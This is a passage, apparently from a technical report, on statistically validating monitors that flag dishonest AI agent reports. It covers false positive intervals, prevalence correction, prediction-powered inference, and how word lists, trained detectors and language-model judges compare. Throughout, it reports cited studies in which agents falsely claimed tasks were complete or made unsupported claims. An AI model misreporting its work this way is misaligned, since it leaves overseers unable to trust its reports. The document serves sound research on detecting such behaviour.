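A false positive rate of 8% based on 16 flags among 200 honest statements is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If p is the observed rate and n the number of honest statements, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Unlike the simpler formula p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), it still gives a sensible range when there are no flags at all.

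| Flags | Honest statements | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% to 6% |
| 4 | 50 | 8% | 3% to 19% |
| 16 | 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| 80 | 1,000 | 8% | 6% to 10% |

If a classifier flags none of 60 honest statements, that is only weak evidence that its false positive rate is low. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A classifier with that false positive rate would wrongly flag about 50,000 statements in an archive of a million honest ones.

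The formula assumes that the statements are independent and equally weighted. Two hundred sentences from 20 reports contain less information than 200 sentences from 200 reports, because an agent tends to repeat its phrasing. When the sample is clustered or weighted, the builder can use a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times with replacement and measures how much the estimate varies. It should draw whole reports or whole tasks, separately from the flagged and unflagged groups. Crayton's paired comparison used 1,200 responses, but its intervals came from resampling the 112 questions behind those responses.

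An acceptance rule should use the interval rather than the observed rate, because otherwise a classifier could pass a tiny study by luck. It might require the upper limit of the false positive rate to be below 10%. The result of 16 flags in 200 would then fail, but 11 or fewer would pass. With 200 honest statements, a classifier with a true rate of 5% has about a 70% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 10% has about a 2% chance. Using more statements would improve a good classifier's chance. The rule also needs a minimum sensitivity, because a list that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

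Comparisons between groups require far more data. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 responses under one prompt condition (2.6%) and 7 of 21 under another (33.3%), but a test across all six conditions did not rule out equal rates (p = 0.11). Crayton estimates that detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 292 responses without unsupported claims in each condition.

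Unequal errors can distort a study's main finding. A prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to increase unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. When a language model relabelled the same cases, the increase shrank to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. If a score will be used to compare models, its acceptance rule should therefore limit the error in the difference between them as well as the error for each model. Crayton recommends fixing this tolerance in advance, but the study was retrospective and could not demonstrate this.

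If the classifier fails, the builder can revise it and test it on new reports, but raising the limit from 10% to 13% after seeing the interval would make the test meaningless.

### Matched pairs

Random samples show how often a classifier errs in use, but not whether it responds to facts or to style. A contrast set, a collection of matched examples that differ in only one respect, can show which. One half of the set keeps the wording and changes the facts, and the other half does the reverse. The examples below are invented.

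| Pair | What the records show | A valid classifier | A classifier that tracks style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All 212 tests pass." / "All 212 tests pass." | The first agent saw every test pass; the second saw four fail | Flags only the second | Flags both or neither |
| "The migration finished without errors." / "Migration successfully completed!" | Both migrations finished without errors | Flags neither | May flag only the second |
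| "I read all 40 files." / "My review covers every one of the 40 files." | Both agents opened three files | Flags both | May flag only one |

No lexical classifier can pass the first kind of test, because it can't tell identical sentences apart. Its sensitivity on these pairs therefore equals its false positive rate. If the builder takes the sentences from real honest reports, the share of pairs that the classifier flags shows how often it will flag agents that use those sentences truthfully. The pairs do test an instrument that also reads the log, because the log differs between the two cases in each pair.

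The pairs with the same facts are a fair test even for a word list, as long as both versions make the same claim. Adding "probably" to "All tests pass" would weaken the claim and could change its label. Before the classifier scores the pairs, two people should confirm from the records that the same label is correct for both versions.

Casademunt and colleagues used pairs with identical wording for another purpose, to train a detector that reads the model's internal activity, which can differ between instructions even when the words are the same. In their example, a model states that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to give false information. The statement is true both times, so a contrast set for overclaims would have to change what the agent did and saw instead of its instructions.

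The builder should report results on matched pairs separately from rates on random samples, because the builder chooses the mix of cases in the matched pairs. A pair with the same facts should count as a success only if both labels are correct. Otherwise, a word list that never flags anything would get a perfect score for consistency, even on a pair in which both agents opened three files and claimed to have read 40.

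## From flags to an estimated rate of dishonesty

A validation study measures a classifier's sensitivity and its false positive rate. Estimating how often a model is dishonest requires both, because the share of reports the classifier flags can be far from the share that are dishonest.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are dishonest, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 15%. It flags 80 of the dishonest reports and 135 of the 900 honest ones, or 215 in all. The apparent rate of dishonesty is 21.5%, more than twice the true rate of 10%, and the precision is 80 / 215, or 37%.

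The flagged share can also be too low. If 800 of the 1,000 reports were dishonest, the same classifier would flag 640 of them and 30 honest ones, giving an apparent rate of 67% when the true rate is 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the base rate at which the error changes direction. The flagged share is too high when the base rate is below f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the false positive rate and s is the sensitivity, and too low when it is above. For this classifier, the error changes direction at a base rate of 43%.

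### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen gave the standard solution in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If q is the flagged share, then

q = b·s + (1 − b)·f = f + b·(s − f),

and solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, b = (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15) = 6.5 / 65 = 10%. Subtracting f removes the flags that would appear even if every report were honest. We then divide because a dishonest report is only 65 percentage points more likely to be flagged than an honest one. The correction applies to the total and doesn't show which flags are wrong, so 63% of them are still false alarms.

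### When the correction fails

The formula gives unstable estimates when sensitivity is close to the false positive rate. If a classifier flags 20% of dishonest reports and 15% of honest ones, a base rate of 10% produces a flagged share of 15.5%. If chance raises that share to 16.5%, the estimated base rate rises from 10% to 30%. When the two rates are equal, the flagged share is the same at every base rate and the formula divides by zero.

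Sensitivity can even be lower than the false positive rate. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave coding agents long chains of tasks and labelled 2,157 of their final reports. The agents claimed completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed, but in only 52% of those they failed. As a sign of failure, such a claim has a sensitivity of 52% and a false positive rate of 73%. (Failing a step is not the same as being dishonest about it.)

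*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that sensitivity is higher than the false positive rate. But Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the correction formula also works when sensitivity is lower. In the coding study, 65% of all steps failed, and unqualified claims of completion appeared in 52% of reports on failed steps and 73% of reports on successful ones. About 59.4% of all reports would therefore contain such a claim, and the formula recovers the 65% failure rate from that figure, since (59.4 − 73) / (52 − 73) ≈ 0.65.

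The estimate can also fall below zero. If the classifier in the main example flagged only 120 of 1,000 reports, the formula would give (12 − 15) / 65, or −4.6%. Even if every report were honest, a false positive rate of 15% would produce 120 or fewer flags less than 1% of the time, so the rate is probably lower for these reports than for those in the validation study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids an impossible result, but readers can't see that the false positive rate used may be too high unless the original estimate is also reported.

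*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies language-model judges that monitor transaction agents. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate of defects. For other batches, the study measured sensitivity per type of defect but the flagged share per turn of conversation, so it gives its corrected rates only as orders of magnitude. The same mismatch would arise if someone measured a word list's error rates on sentences and applied them to whole reports.

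### How uncertain the estimate is

The error rates are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from a validation study in which the classifier flagged 80 of 100 dishonest reports and 30 of 200 honest ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + b²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − b)²·f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of scored reports, m₁ the number of dishonest reports in the validation study and m₀ the number of honest ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side.

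| Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share without correction | 21.5% | 19% to 24% |
| Corrected, treating s and f as exact | 10% | 6% to 14% |
| Corrected, with uncertainty in s and f | 10% | 2% to 18% |

The narrowest interval misses the true rate. About three-quarters of the variance in the widest interval comes from estimating the false positive rate, because most reports are honest. Scoring a million reports instead of 1,000 would narrow the widest interval only to between 3% and 17%, whereas checking 1,000 honest reports instead of 200 would narrow it to between 5% and 15%.

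Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many reports of each kind to label. Their shortcut assumes the classifier is very accurate, and here it would give about three honest reports for each dishonest one. Minimising the full formula gives about eight, close to the nine that a random sample would contain.

A small validation study can leave the corrected rate very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The validation data included only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey can't rule out a rate of zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) describes a similar problem with Covid-19 data from Santa Clara County, California, where 1.5% of people tested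 positive and the measured false positive rate was 0.5%. A true rate near zero is plausible once the analysis allows for uncertainty in the false positive rate.

The variance formula also relies on a bell-curve approximation, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the resulting interval performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version of the interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. For the main example, this version gives an interval of 1% to 18%.

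### Two models with the same rate of dishonesty

Suppose two models are each dishonest in 10% of their reports, and the classifier catches 80% of the dishonest reports from each. Model A describes finished work by listing the commands it ran, while Model B writes "successfully completed", so the classifier's false positive rate is 5% for A and 25% for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of dishonesty | 10% | 10% |
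| Flagged share | 12.5% | 30.5% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with a shared false positive rate of 15% | −3.8% | 23.8% |

The 18-point gap in the flagged shares comes entirely from how the models phrase honest reports. Real agents also differ in phrasing. Some of the coding agents that Dhuri tested announced completion far more often than others. Correcting both models with the average false positive rate makes the comparison worse because it divides the gap by 0.65, widening it to almost 28 points.

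Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that borrowed rates cause. In the notation used here, if the borrowed rates are s′ and f′,

error = [b·(s − s′) + (1 − b)·(f − f′)] / (s′ − f′).

When dishonesty is rare, the share of honest outputs, 1 − b, is close to 1, and an error in the false positive rate matters most. Using a borrowed false positive rate of 15% when the correct figure is 20% would turn a true dishonesty rate of 10% into an estimate of 17%.

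Fiedler shows this problem in real data. Language-model judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. This judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

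As a safeguard, Fiedler recommends comparing s − f, known as Youden's J, between the models. Equal values are necessary for sharing error rates but not sufficient. This limitation is especially serious for word lists because a model that uses more of the listed phrases may use them in both honest and dishonest reports, which raises s and f together. Suppose a third model has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its J is 75 points, the same as Model A's. If 10% of its reports are dishonest, the classifier flags 27.5% of all its reports, and correcting that figure with Model A's error rates gives an estimate of 30%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore need separate comparisons. Even a comparison that finds no clear difference may not justify sharing error rates. In mathematics, the same judge's J did not differ clearly between Gemma and Qwen, but sharing error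 rates turned Gemma's true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

### Before-and-after comparisons

A change of instructions can have the same effect as a change of model. Suppose an operator tells agents to avoid phrases such as "successfully" and "fully verified". The agents are still dishonest in 10% of their reports, but the classifier's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% and its false positive rate from 15% to 3%. The flagged share drops from 21.5% to 7.7%, which looks like a large improvement in honesty. Correcting the new share with the old error rates gives an estimated dishonesty rate of −11%, which is impossible.

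A useful change can also appear harmful. If new instructions halve dishonesty to 5% but also tell agents to state clearly what they completed, sensitivity might rise to 85% and the false positive rate to 30%. The flagged share would then increase to 33%.

The old and new instructions lead to different wording in the reports, so the evaluator has to check a sample from each condition against the records and calculate separate error rates. Randomly assigning tasks to the instructions would not remove this difference.

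### Combining a few labels with many flags

If evaluators need fresh labels for every model, they may wonder what the classifier adds. Prediction-powered inference is a way of using both. Its estimate is

flagged share of all scored reports − (flagged share of the labelled sample − dishonest share of the labelled sample).

Suppose evaluators run the classifier on the 1,000 reports and also label another 200, drawn at random from the same source. Of the 200, 20 are dishonest and the classifier flags 43. The flagged share is 11.5 points higher than the dishonest share, so the method subtracts 11.5 points from the 21.5% flagged in the larger set, which gives an estimated dishonesty rate of 10%. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), intervals computed by treating predictions as true labels missed the correct value.

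Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, adds a weight λ that controls how much the flags matter:

estimate = dishonest share of the labelled sample + λ·(flagged share of all scored reports − flagged share of the labelled sample).

If the labelled sample by chance has a higher proportion of flagged reports than the larger set, it probably also has too many dishonest ones, so the formula lowers the estimate. Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased.

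*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. Applied to the 200 labelled and 1,000 scored reports, the formulas give the following 95% intervals.

| Method | Estimate and margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% ± 8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 5.8 points |
| Labelled reports alone | 10% ± 4.2 points |
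| PPI++ with the best λ (0.29) | 10% ± 3.7 points |

Ignoring the classifier is better than either of the first two methods. PPI++ helps only as much as labelling about 46 more reports would. This classifier is too inaccurate to add much, although its figures may have looked respectable at first.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using labels alone. For a classifier that is equally accurate on honest and dishonest reports and can score an unlimited number of them, their condition requires an accuracy of at least 85%, rising to about 93% when the base rate is 10%. They tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met the condition, though one judge did on an easier benchmark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly reports that using a judge in statistical tests of a model's failure rate helps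 only when the judge has high sensitivity and a low false positive rate.

Angelopoulos describes PPI++ as essentially never worse than using labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this guarantee holds only for large samples. With few labels, PPI++ is better only if the classifier's output correlates strongly enough with the true labels, and the required correlation depends on the number of labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels needed to detect an effect of a given size.

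These methods also assume that nobody used the labelled reports to build the classifier. When there are too few labels to set some aside, the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) can use the same labelled set to train a classifier and correct its errors. It can help with a trained word-frequency model, but not with a word list that someone revised by hand after reading the labelled reports.

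### What each method assumes

Evaluators often want to reuse old labels. The table shows the effect of applying last month's labels to this month's reports when this month's true rate of dishonesty is 10%. In one case, the rate was 20% last month and the classifier's error rates have not changed. In the other, the rate was already 10% last month, but a change in style has since raised the false positive rate from 15% to 25%. The λ for PPI++ stays at 0.29 in both cases.

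| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate after dishonesty falls | Estimate after style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled reports alone | The base rate | 20% | 10% |
| PPI++ | The base rate and the flagged share of comparable reports | 18.1% | 12.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between flags and labels | 13.5% | 19% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Sensitivity and the false positive rate | 10% | 23.8% |

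Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains unbiased when only the base rate changes. They assume that the relationship between the true label and a judge's behaviour is the same in both sets of reports, though they acknowledge that length and style can also influence the judge. This assumption is much harder to defend for a lexical classifier, because wording is its only input.

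The false positive rate can change even if the model's style doesn't. Suppose a word list flags 20% of honest reports of success and no honest admissions of failure. If three-quarters of the honest reports describe successes, the false positive rate is 15%. Harder tasks might reduce that share to half, which would lower the rate to 10%. Taking a new random sample from each model and period avoids having to guess whether the rate has changed. With such a sample, PPI++ is usually the better choice.

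Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether a published rate is corrected, which reports the error rates came from, and what the interval includes. For the example with 200 random labels, they could report an estimated 10% dishonesty (6% to 14%, using PPI++), a flagged share of 21.5%, a sensitivity of 80% (58% to 92%) and a false positive rate of 15% (11% to 21%). The interval for sensitivity is wide because the estimate rests on only 20 dishonest reports.

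## Word lists, trained classifiers and language-model judges compared

A correction can remove the bias from a flagged share, but narrowing the interval much without more labels requires a more accurate instrument. The two obvious alternatives to a word list are a classifier trained on labelled reports and a language-model judge. In the largest comparison on agents' messages, trained classifiers far outperformed judges, but part of the gap may come from how the study chose and labelled its examples.

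### How a word-frequency classifier works

TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", turns a report into a list of numbers, one for each word or phrase. In its simplest form,

x = c · ln(N / n),

where c is how often the phrase occurs in the report, N is the number of training reports and n is the number of those that contain the phrase. If "the" occurs in all 10,000 training reports, its value is ln 1 = 0. If "successfully" occurs in 2,000 of them, each use counts ln 5 = 1.6, and if "manual review" occurs in 500, each use counts ln 20 = 3.0.

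Logistic regression combines these numbers into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Training adjusts a and the weights w so that dishonest reports score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. It also penalises large weights, which limits how much influence a phrase can gain from a few examples. Suppose training gives a = −2, a weight of 0.8 for "successfully" and a weight of −0.5 for "manual review". A report with neither phrase scores 0.12. Adding "successfully" raises the score to 0.33, and adding "manual review" as well lowers it to 0.10.

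The builder of a word list has to guess which phrases matter and in which direction, whereas a trained classifier learns both from labelled examples. The classifier can also use words that nobody would have put on a list, but these are often hard to interpret. "Chicago" is one such word in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025). Participants in that study who saw only the predictive words often gave speculative or inconsistent explanations.

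Advani's linear classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Its training gives the rare false successes the same total weight as the far more common true ones. This makes the classifier less likely to label everything honest, but it also means that its scores are not probabilities of dishonesty. At a 7% base rate of false successes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 7%, and a score of 0.9 to about 40%, assuming the scores are perfectly calibrated for balanced data. The threshold should therefore be chosen using validation data.

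*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies almost the same method to the text of questions, as a baseline for detectors that read a model's internal activity. A detector provides evidence of internal information only if it beats this baseline. Any expensive instrument for measuring honesty should pass a similar test.

### Early results on TruthfulQA

*Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response* (Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin, 2023) tested whether style alone could reveal false answers. Four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The researchers then trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to separate true answers from false ones using 220 linguistic features, such as the number of different adjectives. The classifier reached 78.7% accuracy, but most of the answers were false, so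 labelling every answer false would have been almost as accurate.

| GPT-3 version | Accuracy of the classifier | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci | 75.6% | 76.8% |

The classifier beat this simple strategy only for Curie, by about two percentage points on a test set of fewer than 170 answers. When the researchers trained it on TruthfulQA and tested it on a set of elementary science questions, or did the reverse, accuracy fell to between 24% and 26%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The classifiers may mostly have predicted whichever label was more common in their training data. For example, a classifier that labelled every answer true would be correct for about 23% of Davinci's answers to TruthfulQA. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier was often biased towards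 one label.

The way a benchmark is written can also make true and false answers differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined a later version of TruthfulQA that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Six features based on negation, hedging, length and word variety distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation contributed most, probably because the correct response to a misconception is often a denial. On another benchmark, HaluEval QA, the same features had an AUROC of 0.973, largely because invented answers averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3.

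Namjoo and colleagues treat these differences as faults in the benchmarks and offer a method for removing the pairs that cause them. Someone building a lexical classifier could use the same six features to check a validation set. If length alone separates the honest reports from the dishonest ones, a high score is weak evidence that the classifier measures honesty.

### Detectors and judges on agents' work

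Advani trained three detectors to separate false successes from true ones in customer-service conversations. The first was the linear classifier described above. The second, XGBoost, used the same word frequencies but combined hundreds of small decision trees. The third, DeBERTa, is a neural network with 184 million parameters that takes word order into account. The table gives their AUROC on four kinds of test conversation.

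| Test conversations | Linear classifier | XGBoost | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| From a model not used in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| About tasks not used in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

The neural network had no clear advantage, which suggests that word frequencies contain most of the signal these detectors can use. On average, the detectors performed nearly as well on unseen models, but they did worse in a new business domain. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the linear classifier's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83, but lowered XGBoost's from 0.66 to 0.54. The linear classifier is therefore the safer choice for a new domain with few labels.

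Advani also asked five language models whether the agent had completed its task in a sample of 295 conversations. Different versions of the prompt removed the closing message, added a checklist, removed all of the agent's prose or asked for a turn-by-turn analysis. The best result in separating false from true successes was an AUROC of 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Supplying the task specification, including the expected actions, gave 0.63. (In Anthropic's lie-detection tests, a model judging its own replies averaged 0.82.)

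Advani blames the judges' tendency to trust confident closing language, but this can't be the whole explanation. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered that of another judge, DeepSeek-R1.

The detector and the judge were tested on data with different base rates, so comparing their sensitivity at a similar false positive rate is fairer than comparing it at the same flag rate. Advani reports the sensitivities below for XGBoost and Sonnet, and the false positive rates are calculated from his other figures.

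| Share flagged | Detector: sensitivity | Detector: true successes flagged | Judge: sensitivity | Judge: true successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

When the detector and the judge each wrongly flag about 15% of true successes, the detector catches 89% of false successes and the judge catches 25%. The detector therefore performs better on these data, although it had thousands of labelled examples and the judges had none.

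Training also made a large difference in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025), a study of human deception. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 63% accuracy when its prompt included a few examples, and with 92% accuracy after training. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with examples in its prompt, reached 75%. On transcripts of people describing someone they liked or disliked, a small trained text model was more accurate than GPT-4o (68% against 56%), but on courtroom testimony GPT-4o was more accurate (80% against 76%).

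Advani repeated his comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. The detectors received only each agent's sequence of app calls. All 1,879 runs had failed, but the agents had recorded success in 1,425 and failure in the other 454. XGBoost separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen tasks and 0.86 on unseen models, while the best judge reached 0.54.

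The comparison with the judges is unfair. They were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for every run. A judge that always answered "no" with full confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5. The judges also did not see whether the agent had recorded success or failure.

The AppWorld detector takes no prose as input, so its result doesn't support using vocabulary to detect dishonesty. Its strongest sign of an honest failure was the agent looking up its supervisor's profile immediately after messaging the supervisor. A monitor that scored a final message on arrival couldn't use this sign, because the lookup would not have happened yet.

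### Checks for circular labels

The detector for customer-service conversations has a more serious problem. It may have learned to reproduce Advani's search patterns, because he identified false successes by searching the closing messages for certain phrases and the detector was trained on those same messages. He reports three checks for this.

| Check | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
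|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30 most informative words and phrases | AUROC falls from 0.940 to 0.939 | The detector depends on a few trigger phrases | Related phrases may take their place |
| Train on everything except the closing message | AUROC is 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone | The detector works only by recognising phrases in the labelled message | The remaining text includes tool output, and nothing shows how well this version handles new tasks |
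| Repeat the study on AppWorld | AUROC is 0.95 | False success exists only because of the search patterns | Wording may still be a poor way to detect it |

None of these checks corrects for how the two groups were chosen. A false success had to contain a completion phrase and no admission of failure, whereas a true success could contain anything. The detector's most informative features include "I cannot", "unable to" and "to a human", all of which appear in the patterns for admissions. A successful run may contain such a phrase, for example when the airline's rules require the agent to refuse a refund, but a run labelled false success can't. The detector can therefore learn to treat "I cannot" as a sign of honesty just from how the labels were made.

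The effect could be large. Suppose the labelling rule matches every false success and a share m of true successes. Used as a detector, the rule would have an AUROC of 1 − m/2, counting ties as half. If m were 35%, the rule alone would reach about 0.83, the same as Advani's detector on new tasks. Advani doesn't report m. A better test would compare false successes only with true successes whose closing messages also match the rule.

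The mix of domains provides another shortcut. Telecom conversations make up 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. A detector that only gave telecom conversations a lower score than the rest would have an AUROC of 0.71. This can't fully explain the detector's performance, because it still reached 0.83 on the judges' sample, which Advani describes as balanced across domains. The balance can't have been complete, though, with so few false successes in telecom. The results for transfer between airline and retail (0.66 to 0.70) avoid the telecom shortcut, but they may still be higher because examples were chosen by their wording.

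Studies of human lies also suggest that weaker labels can make classifiers look more accurate. Loconte and colleagues estimate that accuracy is about six percentage points higher on datasets with clear but unverifiable labels than on those with verifiable ones.

### Honesty or task failure

Even without these shortcuts, the detector would measure something narrower than honesty. It compares completed tasks with failed ones that the agent described as successful. When an agent claims success, predicting that the task failed is the same as predicting that the claim is false. This is useful, but if an agent misunderstood a request and sincerely reported success, its report would also count as a false success.

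The detector may also recognise tasks that agents often fail. XGBoost's AUROC fell from 0.94 on a random sample to 0.83 on new tasks, so it probably relied partly on features of particular tasks. Comparing only runs of the same task would test this, because a detector that relied entirely on task difficulty would then have an AUROC of 0.5.

Yang and colleagues point out that a report on a successful task can also be wrong, but in Advani's data such a run counts as a true success, so flagging it would count as a false positive. The detector's false positive rate of about 5% was measured only on true successes. Its training data contained no honest failures, and nobody has published how often it flags them.

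There is some evidence that admissions of failure are trustworthy, which supports treating them as a sign of honesty. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked language models to build or improve other agents and compared their final reports with the records. A report counted as unsupported only if the records contradicted it, so failing a later test was not enough. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of contradictions among them could still be as high as 15%.

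### How judges treat honest speakers

Language-model judges can misread honest wording just as word lists do. In their study of human deception, Miah and colleagues asked LLaMA 3.1 to classify each statement and then explain its verdict. Among the statements about someone the speaker liked or disliked, 16 received explanations that mentioned vagueness. The model called all 16 deceptive, but 11 were truthful. In one of the 16, the speaker said that a group of friends stopped seeing someone because of "that whole reason", without explaining the reason.

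On courtroom testimony, the model labeled 14 speakers deceptive, with vagueness as the stated reason, and 11 of those labels were correct. The usefulness of vagueness as a cue may therefore depend on the setting, as it does for hedges on a word list. The samples and the model are small, and an explanation generated after a label may not describe what led to it.

Language-model judges can also penalise uncertainty when they have the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that they were biased against hedged answers. Hedging barely changed human judges' accuracy, which fell from 87.3% to 87.0%.

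In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested judges on a task that doesn't depend on suspicious wording. In a simple game, a source reports whether each choice earned a point. Its first four reports are accurate, but after that it may start reporting the opposite of every result. A separate record shows the true result of one later round next to the source's report. The source is honest if the two agree and lying if they differ. The payouts of the two options may also have swapped, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

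| Model | Lying source recognised | Honest source called a liar, payouts unchanged | Honest source called a liar, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% to 94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Over 99% | 26% | 48% |

Irrelevant details changed the verdicts on honest sources. Qwen 72B was about 33 to 35 percentage points more accurate when the record covered round 5 instead of round 6. Llama's accuracy changed by 21 to 32 points depending on which letter stood for "honest". With the same payouts, Qwen 72B correctly labelled an honest source 81% of the time when the history was written like sports commentary and 38% of the time when it was written like meeting minutes. These details had little effect on how often the two larger models correctly identified a lying source.

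A judge like this would be a poor monitor where dishonesty is rare. With a sensitivity of 100%, a false positive rate of 38% and 5% of outputs dishonest, only 12% of the outputs it flagged would be dishonest.

The 38% is the most reliable of the figures for the two larger models. The study's rules, if applied separately to each situation, would discount both Llama figures and Qwen 72B's 58%. The models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. They date from 2024, and a newer model that could reason first might do much better.

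### Judges that compare claims with the record

A language-model judge that sees only the text of an agent's report can detect contradictions between sentences, but like a word list, it cannot check the report against what happened. If the judge also has the test log, it can check whether the evidence supports "All tests pass", so two agents that write the same sentence can get different verdicts. Smyth and colleagues, for example, gave their judge outside evidence about which files had reached the agent.

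Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a language-model judge called FaithDetector. It receives a work report and the record of everything relevant that came before the report, but not the user's later complaints. It identifies the checkable claims, compares each with the record and quotes its evidence. Its instructions draw on the types of error the team had found in earlier reports.

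On 419 reports, FaithDetector had a macro-F1 of 93%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports, and each F1 score combines precision and sensitivity. If 37% of these reports were unfaithful, as in the full sample, and FaithDetector misclassified equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful reports, it flagged about 5% of the faithful ones as unfaithful.

Performance depended on the instructions as well as the record. In the baseline test, GPT-6 Astra was given the same reports and records, but the prompt simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, and its macro-F1 was about 13 points lower. Advani's judges were also given tool output in most of his tests, yet did little better than chance. They were older models, and they were judging whether a task was complete, which depends on everything the customer needed and what the company's rules allowed.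 Checking a claim requires only the evidence for that claim.

*The Agent Knew* (2026) also gave a judge the full log. The judge had to quote each claim that the log contradicted, and a second pass discarded any quotation that did not appear in the report. On two test sets, the judge's precision was 91% and 89%, and its sensitivity was 87% and 86%. Another language model supplied the reference labels, so the two models could share some errors.

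A judge also needs instructions on which failures count as deception. *DecepEval* (2026) asks its judge to distinguish an ordinary error from a false claim of completion. In one example, an agent tried to revoke a login credential, but the tool aborted the operation. The agent reported this, and the judge correctly found no deception.

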